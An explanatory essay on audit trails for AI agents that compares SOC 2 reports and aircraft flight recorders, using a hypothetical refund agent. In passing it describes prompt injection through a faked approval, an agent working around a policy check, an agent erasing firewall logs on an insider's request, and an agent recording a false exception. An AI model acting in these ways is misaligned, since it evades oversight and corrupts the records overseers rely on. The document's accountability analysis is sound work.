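# Audit trails for AI agents: what SOC 2 and flight recorders offer, and what is lost when reasoning is not recorded

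## What is an audit trail, and why does an AI agent need its own kind?

An audit trail is a chronological record of events in a computer system, detailed enough for someone who was not there to work out what happened. Companies and public bodies have long used audit trails to track what their staff do with files, accounts and money. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools and act on the results. Agents now delete files, send messages and issue payments, often without anyone watching each step. When an agent does something wrong, its owner also turns to the audit trail, but engineers designed that record around human users.

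### How an agent pays a refund

A language model only takes in text and produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, uses that text to take actions such as opening a database or moving money.

A hypothetical furniture retailer uses an AI agent for customer service. The agent can look up orders, search the company's policy pages and issue refunds. Policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and later refunds need a supervisor's approval. A customer writes to ask for a refund on an $1,800 sofa.

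1. The harness assembles the context, meaning everything the model gets to read at this step: the company's standing instructions, a description of the available tools, and the customer's message.
2. The model writes a reasoning trace (text for its own use, also known as a chain of thought) to the effect that it needs the delivery date. It then writes a tool call, a structured request to look up order 48213.
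3. The harness carries out the call. The order database returns the price and a delivery date 45 days in the past.
4. The harness adds that result to the context and runs the model again on the longer text.

The cycle then repeats. The model requests the refund policy, and the harness fetches some passages. The model writes a few more lines of reasoning and calls the refund tool for $1,800. The harness passes the call to the payment system, which sends the money, and the model sends the customer a polite note. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes much the same cycle, in which the system takes instructions, gathers more context from other resources as it works, processes the results and may take an action. The paper does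 not cover models that answer only from their training data.

Three weeks later an accountant notices a refund that policy did not allow. The payment system's log has one line about it:

```
2026-09-14 10:42:07  user=svc-support  cmd=refund  order=48213  amount=1800.00  result=OK
```

That line has at least four possible explanations. The policy search may have returned an old page with a 60-day window. The customer's message may have included a sentence written to look like a supervisor's approval, and the model treated it as real. Another agent, which summarises customer histories, may have written "exception granted" when nobody had granted one. Or the model may have had the correct page in its context and got the dates wrong. The retailer would need to fix something different in each case.

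PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes a milder dispute of this sort that has already reached a tribunal. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket after his grandmother's death and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. No such policy existed. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024 the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. The company was liable regardless of why the chatbot made the mistake. That settles the matter for the customer, but it doesn't help a company find the fault or decide whether a supplier, an engineer or a manager should answer for it internally.

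### Log, audit trail, monitoring and audit

A log is any time-ordered record that a system writes about its own operation. Engineers keep logs mainly to find bugs, and may throw them away after a few weeks. An audit trail is a log that should let someone other than the operator reconstruct events and check that nobody has changed the record. The definitions in NIST's glossary differ in a similar way. An *audit log* is a chronological record of system activities, while an *audit trail* must also be sufficient to reconstruct and examine a sequence of events from beginning to result.

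Monitoring means watching records as they arrive, while there may still be time to step in. An alert on every refund above $1,000 would be monitoring. An audit is a review that people carry out, and it covers more than the records: in a chapter of its computer security handbook, NIST's *Audit Trails*, the agency defines auditing as the review and analysis of management, operational and technical controls, with the trail as one source of information for it. An auditor at the retailer might use a year of refund records to judge whether the 30-day rule has any force in practice. (The same chapter treats "real-time auditing" and monitoring as synonyms, so the vocabulary was never tidy.)

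Agent developers also use the word "observability" for tools that trace prompts, tool calls and timings so that a team can debug its own system. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes the gap between observability and auditability as an old one that earlier work on tamper-evident logs had already addressed for other kinds of system. According to the paper, agents now take the consequential and disputable actions that used to come only from human operators and cloud services.

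*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, which is the most helpful distinction for thinking about the refund. Accountability is the goal, meaning that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is the system's capacity to produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for that. Auditing is reconstructing behaviour and reaching a verdict from the evidence. In the paper's running example, an office agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Even a diligent audit department may be unable to resolve that complaint if the agent's software never stored the relevant facts.

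They conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is too strong if "accountable" has its everyday meaning, since the tribunal held Air Canada to account without needing to establish why its chatbot went wrong. It is close to true by definition in their narrower sense, which requires a verdict to rest on evidence. The claim matters in practice because an investigator can piece together surviving records but cannot add details that nobody recorded at the time.

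### What a conventional trail takes for granted

According to the NIST handbook chapter, which dates from the era of dial-up modems, an event record should specify when the event occurred, the user ID associated with it, the program or command that initiated it, and the result. The retailer's log line includes all four, but that isn't enough for the accountant.

The chapter's examples show why those fields were more useful when the users were people. A clerk in a personnel office prints far more records than the average user, which could mean that the clerk is selling personal data. An engineer uses the modem extensively in the week before quitting. In both cases the trail leads to a named person who received certain information, made a decision and acted on it, and a manager can question that person. NIST also expected the trail to deter users from trying to get around the rules, which works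 on people who know that a log records their actions and who could lose their jobs.

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries warn that governance mechanisms built for human actors do not always carry over to agents. For audit trails, the first problem is the user ID. The name `svc-support` in the log line is a service account, which is a login for software rather than a person. If forty copies of the agent and a nightly script all use it, the ID does not show which of them acted. If the support staff use it too, the accountant cannot tell whether a human issued the refund.

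Shared accounts also help thieves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and uses them to modify contracts and approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because the account they list had permission. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that let an investigator distinguish between running copies of the same agent. The investigator could then see which copy made a payment, but not what that copy had been reading.

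What the agent reads changes at every step. A clerk who knew the refund policy on Monday will probably still know it on Tuesday, but an agent's knowledge of a case is mostly the text the harness has just assembled, including search results, database rows and other people's messages. Some of that text may come from an attacker who has planted instructions in it (prompt injection). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents may act differently on prompts that appear identical, because of randomness in the model, variations in the context or changing external inputs. A copy of the customer's message and the company's instructions is therefore not enough to explain the payment. For this reason, *Agent Flight Recorder* treats the unit of harm as the sequence of what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, whom it consulted, and where the command ran.

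A log that saves the agent's full context at every step grows quickly, because each entry repeats everything before it. If each step adds 1,000 words to the context, after twenty steps the context holds 20,000 words and the log holds 210,000. The six agencies make the more general point that agent logs grow large and repetitive, which makes it harder to extract anything meaningful from them.

Delegation separates a decision from the agent that carries it out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple example in which agent A asks agent B to delete a file, B deletes it, and it becomes unclear who is accountable. Nian and colleagues describe a longer chain, in which agent B invokes a third-party add-on that calls an outside service and gets sensitive data back. The log records B's call to the service, but not A's request or the fact that the software picked the add-on while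 the task was running. At the retailer, the summarising agent that wrote "exception granted" would not appear in the payment log.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests assigning accountability beforehand to roles, such as the owner of the system or the person with authority to approve, instead of relying on finding a single decisive actor afterwards. This seems sensible for deciding who answers to the customer, but the named owner still has to find out which agent to fix.

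The model behind a product name may also change between a mistake and its investigation, whereas an employee remains the same person. An investigator who asks an AI assistant a customer's question again may therefore be testing a different system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The complaint arrives months after the assistant's launch. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model served that customer, which prompt templates and generation settings were active, and who had approved them. The date alone may not identify the version, because engineers may have switched on a new one for only some users. According to the paper, this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads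 in many current deployments.

### Four questions about the refund

An audit trail for agents has to be judged by what an investigator can learn from it. For the $1,800 refund there are four things to find out:

- What happened?
- Who authorised it?
- Is the record trustworthy?
- Why did the agent do it?

An audit trail needs to include blocked attempts as well as completed actions. Nian and colleagues suppose that their office agent first tried to send a different email, ran into a policy check, changed the text, and got a person's approval on the second attempt. A log of completed actions would contain only a database query and an email, so an auditor could not tell whether the agent did the job cleanly or worked around a control. NIST made a similar point about people years ago, when it insisted on recording both failed and successful log-on attempts.

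Authority is hard to establish because a tool can permit an action that policy forbids. The refund tool accepted a call for $1,800, so the agent was technically allowed to make it. That doesn't show whether anyone with the power to waive the 30-day rule had done so. The answer might involve the customer, a supervisor, or the engineer who set up the tool without a check on the delivery date. Booth and colleagues put the general problem to the public as an open question, asking how to bind an agent's actions back to a human authorisation.

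Trust in the record depends on its integrity and completeness. Integrity means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since the system wrote them. Completeness means that the system recorded every relevant action. Agents can threaten both, sometimes without a technical break-in. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has wide write access to company machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

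The last question is contested. The five conditions that Nian and colleagues set for a defensible audit cover what the system did, in what circumstances, whether it complied, who was responsible and whether the evidence is sound, but not the agent's reasons. Booth and colleagues, by contrast, ask how agents could log their "actions and intent" in a verifiable way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* tells developers to capture reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of software design patterns for agents, also calls for a record of why the agent decided to act, but its sample code for this record fills in the time, session, action name, phase and any error, with no field for a reason.

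An audit trail can establish that the refund broke the rule without recording the agent's reasons. Delivery was 45 days earlier and the limit was 30, so the refund was a violation unless a supervisor approved an exception. But to prevent another one, the retailer has to work out which of the four explanations is correct. A saved copy of the context would reveal an outdated policy page, a fake approval in the customer's message or a false note from the other agent, although finding one of these would not prove that the model acted on it. If the context held the correct page and nothing suspicious, only the reasoning trace could help explain the refund, and only if someone had kept it and it reflected what actually drove the model's output.

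## What does a SOC 2 report prove, and what part do logs play in it?

A System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on whether a service company's controls meet criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A control is any step a company takes to prevent or catch errors and abuse, such as the furniture retailer's rule that a supervisor must approve late refunds. These reports date from 2011, and many companies now need one to satisfy a contract with a business partner, according to *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, an article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy.

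Suppose the retailer rents its refund agent from a supplier. The supplier hosts the harness, keeps the logs and runs the screen where supervisors approve late refunds. The retailer can't inspect any of this, so it asks for the supplier's SOC 2 report. The report could help answer two of the retailer's questions, who authorised a refund and whether the record is trustworthy, but only in a general way.

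### From company accounts to computer systems

SOC 2 takes its method from financial auditing. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires the managers of a public company to assess every year whether its internal control over financial reporting works. Internal control means the procedures that keep the accounts reliable, such as a rule that nobody may approve a payment they requested. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to attest to the managers' assessment. The auditor gives an opinion on the procedures and does not vouch for each payment.

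Smaller public companies are already exempt from the auditor's part, and in May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed exempting many more. Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal* reports the SEC's estimate that about 81% of reporting companies would be exempt, although together they represent only about 6.5% of the market by public float.

The AICPA extended the approach to information systems. IAS Plus' *AICPA proposed revision of trust services criteria* explains that the AICPA adapted principles from the 2013 framework of COSO, a committee of accounting and finance associations, when it drafted the present SOC 2 criteria. Companies usually use that framework to assess their controls over financial reporting.

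Securities law also regulates the records themselves. SEC Rule 17a-4 (17 CFR 240.17a-4) sets out which records broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for themselves or their clients) must preserve, for how long and in what form. For many years, firms that kept these records electronically had to use storage that nobody can rewrite or erase, known as WORM ("write once, read many"). The SEC (2022) published amendments that kept WORM as an option and added an audit-trail alternative, according to its guide for firms, *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers*.

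The alternative, in paragraph (f)(2)(i)(A) of the rule, allows a firm to use an editable system if that system keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must include every modification and deletion, the date and time of each action and, where applicable, the identity of the person who took it. According to the SEC chair's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, the firm must be able to recreate an original record even if someone has modified or erased it.

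This kind of audit trail covers changes to a record but leaves out most of what happened before the record existed. According to the law firm WilmerHale's memo *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), the requirement applies to final records, not to drafts or iterations that a firm would not otherwise have to keep. For example, the audit trail covers the daily list of purchases and sales that a broker-dealer must keep, but not each update to the information during the day. A supplier that applied the same standard to the refund agent would keep the refund entry and any later edit to it, but could discard the policy page, the customer's message and the reasoning trace.

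### What the accountant examines

The supplier's managers first write a description of the system, covering what the service does, which software, people and data it involves, and which controls they rely on. The accountant then tests their claims against two sets of AICPA criteria, which the US Department of Labor (2022) includes in a list of standards. The accountant uses the Description Criteria to judge the managers' description and the Trust Services Criteria to judge the design and operation of the controls.

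The Trust Services Criteria have five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Nearly every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier chooses whether to add the others. Processing integrity covers whether a system handles transactions completely, accurately and with authorisation. Without it, a report that covers only security could list no exceptions even if the agent pays refunds that it shouldn't.

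In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on the supplier's description of its system and on the design of its controls at a single date. For example, the accountant might conclude that on 30 June the supplier had an approval screen that would stop unapproved late refunds if it worked as described. A Type 2 report also gives an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six to twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and their results.

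If an engineer switched off the approval screen on 1 July, the Type 1 report would still be true. An accountant preparing a Type 2 report for the whole year should notice, but would need records from July to do so. In SOC 2, logs mainly serve as evidence that a control worked on days when the accountant wasn't there.

Neither type of SOC 2 report is a certificate, a point the AICPA's Amy Pawlicki discusses in the Journal of Accountancy podcast *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*. The accountant can give a favourable opinion overall and still list individual tests that failed, which a customer who reads only the opinion page will miss.

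### Four criteria that involve logs

The current criteria are the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus – 2022)* (2023). Four of them relate most directly to an agent's records. The right-hand column gives examples for the refund agent and is not part of the criteria.

| Criterion | What the company has to do, in short | Records an accountant might ask for |
|---|---|---|
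| CC6.1 (access) | Restrict access to systems and information that need protection | A list of the accounts that can call the refund tool, and who granted each permission |
| CC7.2 (monitoring) | Watch systems for anomalies that could point to attacks, disasters or errors, and analyse them | Alerts about unusual refunds, and proof that someone looked at them |
| CC7.3 (incident evaluation) | Decide whether a security event is an incident, and act on it if so | Tickets with the decision and the reasons for it |
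| CC8.1 (change management) | Authorise, test, approve and document changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures | Test results and sign-offs for a new model version or new standing instructions |

None of these SOC 2 criteria prescribes the format or fields of a log entry, sets how long a company must keep its logs, or requires a copy of what an agent read. *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* (Colby, 2023), from the audit firm Linford & Co, notes that the criteria document does not define the controls. Under each criterion the AICPA publishes "points of focus", which describe features that good controls often have. Baker Tilly's guide, *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, says that a company's controls need not address every point. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* calls the 2022 points "new control requirements",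 which seems too strong. One supplier might save the agent's full context at every step and another only the line that begins with `svc-support`, and both could have favourable reports.

CC7.3 may never apply to the sofa refund. If the agent simply got the dates wrong, nobody broke in, and the supplier might not treat the refund as a security event.

CC8.1 is probably the most useful of the four for agents. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that needed to know which model version and prompt template had served a customer months earlier, and good change records would contain the answer. Wolf & Company also stress that nobody should approve or test their own changes. However, the supplier first decides what counts as a change, and it might have a strict process for new code but let any engineer edit the agent's standing instructions. An accountant who noticed this could object,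 since the criterion covers procedures and data as well as software.

In October 2026 the AICPA opened a consultation on revised Trust Services Criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes the draft, which adds points of focus on how companies govern AI, monitor their models and manage training data. Other new points cover manipulated prompts, poisoned data, the risks of automated decisions, and disclosing when an AI system produced an output. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the revision, it will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, and accountants may adopt it earlier.

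O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* that a second consultation, on the criteria for describing a system, followed in November. The AICPA has also joined a private company in offering a certification for agents that is separate from SOC 2, according to Bramwell (2026) in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. Several of the draft's topics would matter to the retailer, most obviously prompt manipulation, but none of the topics Umesh lists is about what an agent's log should contain.

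### What a sample of 25 refunds can show

Accountants usually test a control on a sample. Suppose the agent paid 20,000 late refunds last year, all of which needed a supervisor's approval, and 200 (1%) had none. The accountant picks 25 of the 20,000 at random and looks for the approvals.

Each refund in the sample has a 99% chance of being properly approved. The chance that all 25 are is 0.99 multiplied by itself 25 times, or about 78%. So the chance of finding at least one unapproved refund is:

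```
1 - 0.99^25  = 0.22
1 - 0.99^60  = 0.45
1 - 0.99^299 = 0.95
```

If the accountant checks 25 refunds, there is a 22% chance of seeing any sign of the problem. With 60 refunds the chance is under half, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%.

This is less serious than it looks, because the accountant is testing whether the control works, and a control can work despite occasional lapses. If the approval screen failed half the time, a sample of 25 would almost certainly include a failure. Finding no failures in 25 supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 11%. For a clean sample of 60, the figure is about 5%. That may be acceptable for expense forms, but at the retailer it would allow up to 1,000 unapproved refunds a year.

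The sample is nearly useless to someone who wants to know about one particular refund. The chance that the refund for the $1,800 sofa is among the 25 picked from 20,000 is 1 in 800.

The calculation also assumes that the sample is drawn at random from the whole year. Software faults tend to cluster, so all 200 bad refunds might fall in the week after a model update, and an accountant who tested only a few chosen weeks could miss them all.

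Auditors often test automated controls just once or a few times. The same code should treat every refund the same way until somebody changes it, so a single test plus good change records may be enough. That argument works for a date check in the refund tool that rejects any late refund without an approval number, but not for a sentence in the agent's standing instructions that tells the model to respect the 30-day limit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may respond differently to prompts that appear identical. An accountant should therefore test the sentence with a proper sample, as if it were a policy for staff, even though software carries it out.

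### Testing every refund

If the supplier keeps its records in a database, the accountant may not need a sample. A short query could list every late refund without an approval:

```
SELECT refund_id
FROM refunds
WHERE refund_date > delivery_date + 30
  AND approval_id IS NULL
```

It would return all 200, including the sofa refund if it had no approval number. Some of the technology for this already exists. The Journal of Accountancy article on "fast and easy" reports describes tools that connect to a client's systems and pull evidence into a live dashboard, replacing the dozens of screenshots or spreadsheets that clients used to send.

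Testing everything removes sampling error but not other errors. The query can only find refunds that are in the table. If an employee paid one directly through the payment company's website, the accountant would have to compare the supplier's total with the payment company's to find it. Hash chains, which link each log entry to the one before, can expose later changes to the log but not a refund that was never logged.

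An approval number also proves little unless the accountant knows who created it. If the agent that summarises customer histories could fill in the approval field, the query would pass a refund that no supervisor had seen. The accountant would need to check that each approval came from a supervisor's own login, so this test also depends on access controls and CC6.1.

A query can check a rule like "delivered more than 30 days ago", but someone has to read the case to apply a rule like "waive the limit if the customer has a good reason".

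With full testing, the accountant would also have to decide how many failures mean that the control doesn't work, and the criteria don't give a number. A sample usually turns up no failures, or one or two, and a failure prompts more questions. A test of 20,000 refunds will nearly always turn up some. Full testing seems likely to make SOC 2 reports look worse at first, because accountants will find lapses that were always there.

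### What carries over to agents, and what doesn't

Much of the SOC 2 method suits agents. A supplier can name a person responsible for each agent, require human approval for risky actions, record every change to the model and its instructions, and have an outsider test all of this. None of these steps depends on how a language model works. In the sofa case, change records would have shown whether someone had altered the policy search that week, and a proper approval log would have shown whether a supervisor had agreed.

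The accountant's opinion, however, covers the supplier's controls and doesn't establish whether a particular decision was right. The supplier could correctly receive a favourable Type 2 report for a year in which the agent wrongly refunded the sofa, and an unfavourable report wouldn't show that the refund was wrong. A favourable report can reasonably give the retailer some confidence in the controls around the log. If the accountant found that few people could alter the payment records and that the supplier reviewed their access, tampering is a less likely explanation for what the records show.

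That confidence extends only to what the report covers. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, advises readers to check whether a report includes the systems they depend on or carves them out, how old the testing period is, and what has changed since. All three points can be a problem with agents. The supplier probably rents its language model from an AI developer, and the supplier's SOC 2 report may exclude that developer's controls. The supplier may also have replaced the model since the testing period ended. The accountant's tests of the date check would then still be relevant if the code is the same, but any tests of how the agent followed instructions would apply to a model that the retailer no longer uses.

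SOC 2's requirements don't name risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* puts these risks outside the scope of SOC 2, but a supplier can describe a control against prompt injection and have the accountant test it. A supplier without one can leave the subject out and hope that the accountant doesn't raise it.

### Who chooses the controls, and who pays

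The supplier writes the description, selects the controls, decides which categories to include, and hires and pays the accountant. The retailer relies on the result but has no part in any of this. Zeltser notes that audit firms compete for repeat business, which could affect how hard they look at the evidence. He compares a newer certification for agents to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that needed ratings paid the agencies that issued them. SOC 2's payment arrangements have the same weakness, although the accountants, unlike the rating agencies, can lose their professional licence.

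A supplier with 500 customers can't host 500 audit teams, so it commissions one report and shares it with them. In theory, the customers could jointly choose the accountant, but somebody would have to organise them.

Software vendors have added to the pressure. Dozens now sell tools for preparing SOC 2 reports, and the Journal of Accountancy article describes some that promise results in weeks or even hours and refer clients to networks of often small accounting firms. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, says of some template reports that "they're all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". The article also warns that a rushed accountant may rely too heavily on what the client says. The people it quotes work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, so they have an interest in making this argument. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more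 accessible and efficient.

*Delve* (deepdelver, 2026), published anonymously in March 2026, accused the compliance software start-up Delve of producing fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then approved without real scrutiny. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that, if the claims are accurate, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that do not reflect real controls or testing. Delve denies the claims. It says that it doesn't issue reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The allegations do not prove that anyone faked a SOC 2 report.

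In a better-established case from financial auditing, the SEC charged the audit firm BF Borgers and its owner in May 2024 with fraud that affected more than 1,500 company filings. According to the SEC, staff copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as new work. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million in penalties and to stop practising before the SEC. So licences and professional standards do not always prevent fake audits, even in a field that the government supervises much more closely than SOC 2.

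The accounting profession's main answer is peer review, in which accountants from outside a firm inspect its work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains how the AICPA tightened this in 2026. Reviewers should class a firm's SOC 2 engagements as "nonconforming" if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm did not respond to each client's own risks. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may pick about five engagements led by different partners and compare them. The firm may then have to revise its quality procedures or let an outsider review its finished work. The May edition of the AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) also treats the hours a firm spends on SOC 2 engagements as a risk factor.

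The AICPA's ethics guidance addresses the vendors' role in the problem. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants that their independence is at risk under any arrangement that limits their freedom to set the scope and timing of their work, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

These measures should catch careless firms that reuse a template. They are weaker against a firm that invents different evidence for each client, since five made-up reports need not look alike. Machine-readable logs could help here. If the accountant keeps the query and a copy of the refund table, a reviewer can rerun the test and check whether it returns the same 200 refunds, which is impossible with a screenshot. The reviewer would still rely on the supplier for the table.

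## What do flight recorders capture, and why do investigators rely on them?

Aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators can explain a single flight, whereas a SOC 2 report covers a company's controls over many months and would rarely explain a single refund. A large airliner has two recorders, commonly called "black boxes": a flight data recorder, which stores measurements, and a cockpit voice recorder, which stores sound from the flight deck.

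### Measurements and sound

The flight data recorder records readings from sensors around the aircraft, including altitude, airspeed, heading, engine thrust, and the positions of the pilots' controls and of the surfaces that steer the aircraft. A US regulation, 14 CFR 121.344, requires 88 parameters on airliners built after 19 August 2002, and an appendix gives the range, accuracy and sampling interval for each. Altitude and airspeed need one reading a second, but vertical acceleration needs eight, because a jolt may last only a fraction of a second. The recorder must keep at least the last 25 hours of data.

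All this takes up very little space. A recorder that stores 256 readings a second at 12 bits each produces 384 bytes a second, or about 35 megabytes in 25 hours.

The voice recorder usually has four channels, one for a microphone in the cockpit ceiling and the others for crew headsets. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), the recording includes radio calls, conversations with cabin crew, and what the pilots tell each other about their intentions. It also includes engine noise, alarms, clicks and pops, from which an investigator can work out engine speed or when something failed.

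Both recorders keep their memory in an armoured unit. ED-112A, the industry standard for crash protection, requires the unit to survive an impact of 3,400 g, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, and 30 days under 6,000 metres of seawater.

Both recorders take their data automatically from sensors and microphones, rather than from anything the crew writes. A pilot can't edit the readings or choose which ones to keep, but can stop a recorder by pulling its circuit breaker or cutting the power.

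### From 30 minutes of sound to 25 hours

The first voice recorders, in the 1960s, kept 30 minutes of sound. Later models kept two hours and then recorded over the oldest sound. A major crash usually cuts the power, which preserves the last two hours. But after a near miss, the aircraft lands normally and the recorder keeps running, so it may record over the incident.

In July 2017 an Air Canada Airbus, cleared to land on a runway at San Francisco, lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting. It came down to about 100 feet and flew over two of them before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious this was, the cockpit voice recorder had erased the audio of the approach. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates accidents, still found several safety problems, but it had no direct evidence of how the pilots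 had made their decisions or what they thought they were looking at. The NTSB's *Extended Duration Cockpit Voice Recorders* (2018) recommended 25-hour recorders for new and existing aircraft.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, adopted a 25-hour standard in 2016. The standard applies to commercial aircraft above 27,000 kg manufactured after 1 January 2021. The European Union's requirement has the same date and weight limit.

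In the United States, Congress ordered the move to 25-hour cockpit voice recorders in 2024, and the FAA published its final rule in February 2026. The requirement applies to airliners manufactured from 16 May 2025, with later dates for smaller aircraft. The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, an August 2026 notice to operators, lists 16 May 2030 as the deadline for existing airliners. Many aircraft can still legally fly with recorders that keep only two hours of sound.

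For new aircraft, cost was a weak reason to wait. The FAA estimates that a 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,209 more than a two-hour one. Replacing the recorder in an existing aircraft means buying a new unit for about $25,000, or some $582 million for the 23,273 aircraft in the agency's estimate.

### The lost audio of Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 climbing away from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) explains what happened to the recording.

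Alaska Airlines' manual told pilots to pull the cockpit voice recorder's circuit breaker as soon as possible after securing the aircraft, but nobody did. Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024) quotes the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, who described "a very chaotic event" and said that maintenance staff went to fetch the recorder at about the two-hour mark. The surviving audio begins about 80 minutes after the blowout, when the aircraft had been on the ground for more than an hour.

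The captain and a flight attendant had tried several times to speak over the interphone and could not hear each other. Without the recording, the NTSB couldn't determine whether anything other than the noise was responsible, so it couldn't say whether the remedy was better equipment, a different procedure or more training. Its report lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that lost useful audio in this way.

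The flight data recorder, by contrast, held about 68 hours of readings, far more than the required 25, including the whole accident flight. But neither recorder could have explained why the plug came off, because four bolts were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Factory staff had opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets. Boeing's procedures required a removal record, which would have triggered an inspection when the plug was closed again, but nobody created one, and none of the staff said they knew who had opened the plug. Investigators had to work from other evidence, including undamaged bolt holes and a photograph taken in the factory.

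An agent's log can fail in the same way. The retailer's harness might keep a perfect record of the refund while another team changes the policy page without recording it.

### The institutions behind the data

Regulators choose the parameters, so an airline can't leave out one that might embarrass it. This differs from SOC 2, where the supplier selects the controls that the accountant tests. A common list also lets investigators compare aircraft of the same type.

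The people who interpret the data are also meant to be independent. The NTSB doesn't fly, build or regulate aircraft. It does depend on the expertise of companies that fly or build them, because Boeing's engineers know how a Boeing elevator works, and it admits these companies to investigations as "parties". Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which sets the rules for international cases, says that the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and not to apportion blame or liability. US law supports this by barring NTSB reports from civil lawsuits for damages. Witnesses have less reason to hide a mistake if the report can't be used against them in a lawsuit, though prosecutors and claimants can still gather their own evidence.

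Voice recordings get extra protection because they are recordings of people at work. Under 49 U.S.C. 1114(c), the NTSB may not release the audio. It publishes only the parts of a transcript it considers relevant to the accident. The FAA may not use a recording to fine a pilot or take away a licence.

This did not reassure many pilots. Of the 114 comments on the 25-hour proposal, 37 raised privacy concerns. A pilots' union argued that some countries use recordings in criminal cases despite Annex 13. Others expected crews to stop speaking freely if they feared their employer might listen, which would itself be dangerous. The FAA replied that the safety benefit was greater, but acknowledged that it cannot control what an airline does with a recording once investigators return it.

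Most of what airlines learn from flight data comes from flights on which nothing went wrong. In flight data monitoring, an airline downloads readings from ordinary flights, and software flags any flight with, say, an unusually fast approach or a hard landing. Analysts then look for patterns, such as one airport where crews keep arriving too high. ICAO standards and EU rules require this monitoring for large airliners. In the United States it is voluntary, and the FAA generally agrees not to use the data to punish anyone unless they broke the law deliberately.

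The readings usually come from a quick access recorder, which is easier to download but isn't required to have crash protection. The one on the Alaska aircraft held data from its last nine flights. Boeing used more than 100,000 acceleration values from it to estimate how an unbolted plug could have crept upwards.

Sensor data doesn't show why a pilot acted as they did, so aviation also asks people to explain. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report their own errors in confidence to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot can report, for example, that two switches looked alike in the dark. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days.

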